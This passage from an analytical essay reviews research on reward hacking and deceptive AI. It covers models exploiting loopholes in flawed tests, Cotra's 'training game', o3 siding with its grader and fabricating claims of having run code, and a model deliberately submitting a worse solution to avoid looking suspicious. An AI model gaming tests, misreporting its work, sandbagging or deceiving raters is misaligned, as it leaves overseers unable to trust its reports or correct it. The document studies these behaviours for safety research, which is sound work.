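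A mathematical model helps to separate the parts of the argument that follow from ability alone. In Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among $N$ aspects of quality, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. Let $w_i$ be the importance of aspect $i$ to the developer, $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

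$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

The uncovered aspects lose the largest share of their weight, so effort moves away from them. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into these aspects than the developer would choose, usually puts in less, and always delivers lower total quality than it could.

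Suppose readability and accuracy are equally important, but raters can judge only readability. Let the quality of each be the square root of the effort spent on it, let both true weights and the evaluation's weight on readability be 1, and let $\lambda$ be 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy, so its best division of effort is 80% on readability and 20% on accuracy, instead of half on each.

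The model represents greater capability as a larger budget. In this example, an agent with twice the budget still divides it 80 to 20, and both aspects improve by about 41%. The more capable agent is therefore more accurate, even though it neglects accuracy in the same proportion. The proof gives a reason to expect exploits to persist, but no reason to expect them to get worse as ability grows.

Wang and Huang also assume that when an agent combines tools, many pairs of tools create a new aspect of quality, such as whether the output of one suits the other. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Under this assumption, the share of quality that evaluation covers falls towards zero unless the effort spent on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

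One objection is that a rater can judge the finished product without examining every pair. Wang and Huang reply that compressing everything into a single score leaves most aspects uncontrolled. But a score that drops whenever anything important goes wrong would discourage all such failures, even without identifying which one occurred. The argument depends on whether the rater notices that something went wrong, and we can't determine that by counting aspects.

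Wang and Huang also conjecture that there is a threshold of capability beyond which an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent could leave the developer worse off. They assume that evaluation covers less as outputs become more complex, and that an agent can spend effort on reducing the coverage further. They say they haven't proved the conjecture, and that testing it would require sufficiently capable systems.

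### What carries over to human evaluators

Nearly all of this evidence concerns programs that grade other programs, and none of the benchmarks measures how many wrong answers people accept. The comparison between the effort of honest work and the effort of an exploit is the part most likely to apply to human raters, because it doesn't depend on who does the grading. A model faces the same trade-off when raters approve a convincing fabrication as when a test accepts a lookup table. We should therefore expect capable models to exploit people mainly on tasks near the limit of what the models can do.

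The exploit rates and the tricks carry over much less well to human evaluators. Copying a hidden answer file has no effect on a person reading an explanation, and a programmer who opened the fake compiler would soon notice that it was mostly a table. The remedies don't transfer either. Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of successful work, by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and checking each step. Developers have no comparable way to stop raters from trusting a confident tone.

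Human raters are also at a greater disadvantage as models become more capable. A developer can run a thousand more tests on a longer program, but a rater still reads at the same speed. Hard-to-check outputs are therefore a more serious problem for approval training than for automatic grading, unless raters also get better tools.

Eshuijs and colleagues came closer to human approval by using simulated users in their experiments. They didn't find a simple effect of size either, because larger chatbots were less harmful in one setting and more harmful in two.

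It is hard to measure how well larger models' exploits work on people, because these models may make mistakes mostly on harder questions. Suppose that evaluators wrongly accept 30% of mistakes on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. A weak model that makes half its mistakes on each kind has a false positive rate of 45%. A strong model that makes mistakes only on the hard questions has a rate of 60%, even though it has learned no new way to mislead people. A fair test would give models of several sizes the same approval training and compare them only on questions that all of them got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did with two versions of one model. It would also have to test each model before approval training, because a larger one may already be more convincing.

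## Models that reason about their evaluator

Approval training might favour a model that predicts what an evaluator will accept and writes accordingly, just as natural selection, which has no foresight, produced animals that plan. Blind selection would then have produced deliberate manipulation. The limits on what training can find by chance would matter much less. Training would almost never sample a five-part deception by chance, but a model that understood why all five parts were needed could put them together itself.

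### How selection could produce a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, so the cap isn't an optimiser. Most plants aren't either, since they only carry out routines that evolution selected. Humans also plan, so they can do things that evolution never tried, such as building computers.

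Training is an optimiser, and the model it produces may be one too. Hubinger and colleagues concede that when this happens is very poorly understood, and they offer evolution only as an illustration of one optimiser producing another. Like Yudkowsky, they point out that the model's objective may differ from the one used in training. If every door in a training maze is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things instead. A model that plans around its raters might likewise have an objective other than approval, and seek approval only because it serves that objective.

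Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), describes how human feedback could lead to such planning:

1. Developers train a model on many kinds of difficult tasks, partly with human ratings, until it understands the world well and can make creative plans.
2. The model also comes to understand its own training. Its tasks include research on machine learning, its ratings carry information about what people notice and miss, and its developers teach it that it is a model meant to help people.
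3. Raters have systematic blind spots, so a misleading answer sometimes earns more than an honest one.
4. A model that recognises these occasions can mislead people on them and behave well the rest of the time. This earns more than being honest throughout.
5. Training therefore pushes the model towards this strategy, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

Cotra compares the model to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. If the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, she suggests, the model would have received more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. A modern company might reward a model for making its supply chain more efficient from day to day, without noticing that the chain had become more likely to fail in a rare crisis.

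She expects obvious remedies to change how the model deceives its evaluators but not to stop it. If the developers hired more thoughtful raters, the model would look for the mistakes that thoughtful raters make. If they built tests to catch it lying, it would try to work out whether it was in one. Honesty would do as well as the deceptive strategy only if training contained no situation in which the model could tell that deception was to its advantage.

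Cotra assumes that developers race ahead with only basic precautions, and she does not think events will unfold in exactly this way. Her conclusion about strategy also does not specify why a model would play the training game. It might be seeking high ratings for their own sake, or using them to protect some other goal.

### How a habit can do the same work

Critics reply that training can produce the same behaviour without any reasoning about raters. A simple example shows when prediction would earn more than habit. Suppose that raters look up the sources in half of all answers. An invented source earns 1 point if nobody looks it up and 0 if someone does, while admitting ignorance always earns 0.4. A policy that always invents a source averages 0.5, and one that always admits ignorance averages 0.4. Now consider a policy that predicts with accuracy $a$ whether the rater will check, and invents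 a source only when it expects no check. Its average is

$$0.5\,[a + 0.4(1-a)] + 0.5\,(0.4a) = 0.2 + 0.5a$$

At 90% accuracy, the policy earns 0.65 points. It beats constant invention only if its predictions are right more than 60% of the time. If raters never checked, constant invention would earn the full point, and prediction would add nothing. The regular errors that Yudkowsky describes are therefore easy to exploit by habit, and prediction becomes useful when raters differ.

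Even then, a habit may earn as much reward as prediction. If raters rarely look up sources on obscure topics, a policy that invents sources only on those topics could also average 0.65. Reward depends on the answers, not on how the policy arrived at them, so it would not favour the predictor. The therapy chatbot that picked out exploitable users by their favourite colour had learned this kind of habit.

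A model also learns habits that please raters long before it understands its own training, and once those habits work well, it may gain little from thinking about the reward. Defenders reply that in almost any complex task, a model could do slightly better by considering how people will judge it. Cotra adds that it would be risky to assume that training will be strong enough to produce a transformative model, yet weak enough to favour honesty even when dishonesty earns more reward.

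Researchers can change the evaluator to test whether a model is acting on beliefs about it or out of habit. A habit continues until new rewards alter it, whereas a model that acts on its beliefs should adjust as soon as those beliefs change.

### Predicting a flawed test

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for prediction in models learning to write programs. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole accepted an object defined to count as equal to anything it is compared with. The researchers used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to find out which programs really worked.

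The researchers tracked three abilities: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explaining how to exploit the difference. They measured each in three ways. Two language models scored the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems and, separately, its answers to direct questions about a fixed set of programs. They then looked for directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to high scores on those answers.

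In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the direct questions detected the three abilities at about steps 27, 47 and 103 of training. Frequent exploitation began at about step 164. By the end, the model exploited the tests in about 65% of its programs, and its success rate on the complete tests had fallen from a peak of 49% to 12%.

Beigi and colleagues also calculated a combined score, the share of known exploits for which the model's answers clearly showed all three abilities. This score passed 35% about 40 steps before frequent exploitation began, although the length of the lead depends on the cutoff they chose. Their forecasts are more convincing. Versions of the model that exploited the tests less than 5% of the time but had a high combined score exploited them 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already exploited them 15–30% of the time but had a low score reached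 only 25%.

The signal was weak in the smallest model and much stronger in larger ones:

| Model size | Combined score after training | Programs that exploited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold. The smallest model may also have been too weak to write working exploits or to answer the questions well.

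The model could understand the flaw without exploiting it. When the researchers started rewarding real correctness at about step 180, exploitation fell from 40% to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 73%. When they brought back the flawed tests, exploitation passed 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run. Correcting the reward may therefore stop an exploit but leave the model able to resume it quickly.

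When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one, and its explanations of that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before the model began to use it heavily. This fits Wang and colleagues' claim that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. But the model was still receiving rewards from the altered tests, so a habit could also have shifted to the remaining loophole.

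The internal measurements provide some causal evidence. Removing the activity associated with all three abilities reduced exploitation by 26 percentage points and hardly changed the model's accuracy on ordinary programming. The removal also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the flawed tests, and increased outright failures. The activity therefore seems to help the model satisfy the tests in general, not just cheat on them.

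The direct questions mention a "limited proxy evaluator" and ask how a wrong program might get past it, so they only measure whether the model can reason about a flawed test when someone raises the subject. It may not do so while writing a program. In one example, the model at step 40 submitted the object that claims to equal anything and described it as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that this did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. In that case, the model used the exploit before it understood it, as the critics would expect.

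### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to separating prediction from habit. They changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and observed whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly. A model can earn high rewards without reasoning about the grader, so they call a model "reward-seeking" only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does.

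The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles were harmless alternatives, like single and double quotation marks. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model behaved.

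The two parties needed to have opposing preferences. In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users. The researchers tested the corrected method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

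Højmark and colleagues then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more strongly with the grader in conflicts between the grader and either users or the company's leadership. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

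In another task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version often stated this choice in its reasoning.

This is good evidence that o3's behaviour depended on beliefs about its grader, because the documents gave it no reward for either choice. It doesn't show how strongly any model reacts in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured one party, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The reinforcement learning also improved o3's other abilities, so the later version may have been better at applying what it had read.

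OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 wrote more about how it was being graded or monitored as this training went on. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which it said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one exercise about falsifying records, it wrote about whether a language model would judge how believable its answer was. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase. But in another exercise, misconduct was about as common at the end as before, even though o3 wrote much more about oversight. The increase in writing about graders therefore doesn't prove that such writing causes worse behaviour.

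OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that during the attack the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### Work that o3 claimed to have done

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have done things it could not do, such as running code on a laptop. When users questioned these claims, it often defended them with further fabrications. Most of the proposed causes of this behaviour do not require o3 to have predicted anyone's reaction, even though the behaviour looks like deliberate deception.

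The simplest explanation is imitation. People who write about programming run code on laptops, and a model that learned from their writing may write as if it does too. Imitation would also explain false claims that gain the model nothing. For example, o3 told one user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents when it had taken 36 seconds, and the user would have been happier with the truth.

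Transluce also suggested that training may have contributed. Rewarding only correct final answers encourages guessing, and pretending to use a programming tool may have improved o3's accuracy on some training tasks, perhaps by making it work through the steps. A program can give such a reward without any user involved. If raters or reward models also judged the answers but couldn't tell whether code had run, they would have approved of a confident report, and training could have strengthened the habit of pretending even if o3 had no picture of its evaluators.

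Another possible cause is that o3 had no access to its private reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it could either report that the reasoning was unavailable or fabricate an explanation, which only had to resemble the ones people usually give.

Deliberate deception is the only explanation that requires a model of the user. To deceive deliberately, o3 must distinguish what it did from what the user will believe it did, and choose its words because of the difference. A model's reasoning sometimes provides evidence of this that the false claims alone do not. Halstead and Westover asked a smaller model, o3-mini, for the result of a program and insisted that it carry out every step exactly as written. They report that reasoning models frequently reveal an intention to deceive on difficult requests like this one. They suggest that OpenAI's safety training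 could produce this behaviour, but also propose rival explanations and experiments to distinguish them.

Such reasoning is better evidence than a false claim, though the therapy chatbot's private notes show that a model can produce reasons for a habit it already has. A plan to present a guess as a calculation also requires only a very simple picture of the user, as someone who can't see what happened. It doesn't require any insight into what this user tends to check or wants to hear.

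### Evidence that would point to a human rater

Almost all the evidence for prediction concerns evaluators that are programs. Beigi and colleagues' evaluator was a set of tests, and Højmark and colleagues' documents described an automated grader. A model that has learned to think about automated evaluators may not apply the same skill to people.

Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers gave models false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models acted on those beliefs. Reward models imitate human raters, so this is close to acting on beliefs about what humans prefer. They also describe a case from Anthropic's testing in which a model obtained answers it was not supposed to have, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was predicting what an observer would find suspicious,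 but this is a single case, and the observer could have been a person or a program.

Højmark and colleagues' method could directly test whether a model is acting on a belief about people or from a fixed habit. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that human raters look up citations but never check calculations, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Both sets would say that users want accuracy and that automated graders check everything. If the first copy then made up more calculations and the second made up more citations, with no new rewards for either, they would be acting on a belief about people. A fixed habit would produce the same errors in both.

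The beliefs should be new to the model, so that it can't rely on cues that training has already rewarded. Stating them in the prompt would not work well, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a stated preference as a test and choose what they think the evaluator wants to see. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote code in the users' preferred style because it thought the evaluator wanted that.

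A stricter version would describe individual raters. Suppose a model learned that one rater was a chemist and another a lawyer, and it then made fewer of its errors in chemistry for the first and fewer in law for the second. It would be tailoring its deception to each person, which a habit learned from all raters pooled together could not do. Researchers could then remove the internal activity associated with the rater, as Beigi and colleagues did for their tests. If the tailoring depended on predicting the rater, the errors should no longer avoid the rater's field, and real chemists and lawyers should catch more of them, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same.
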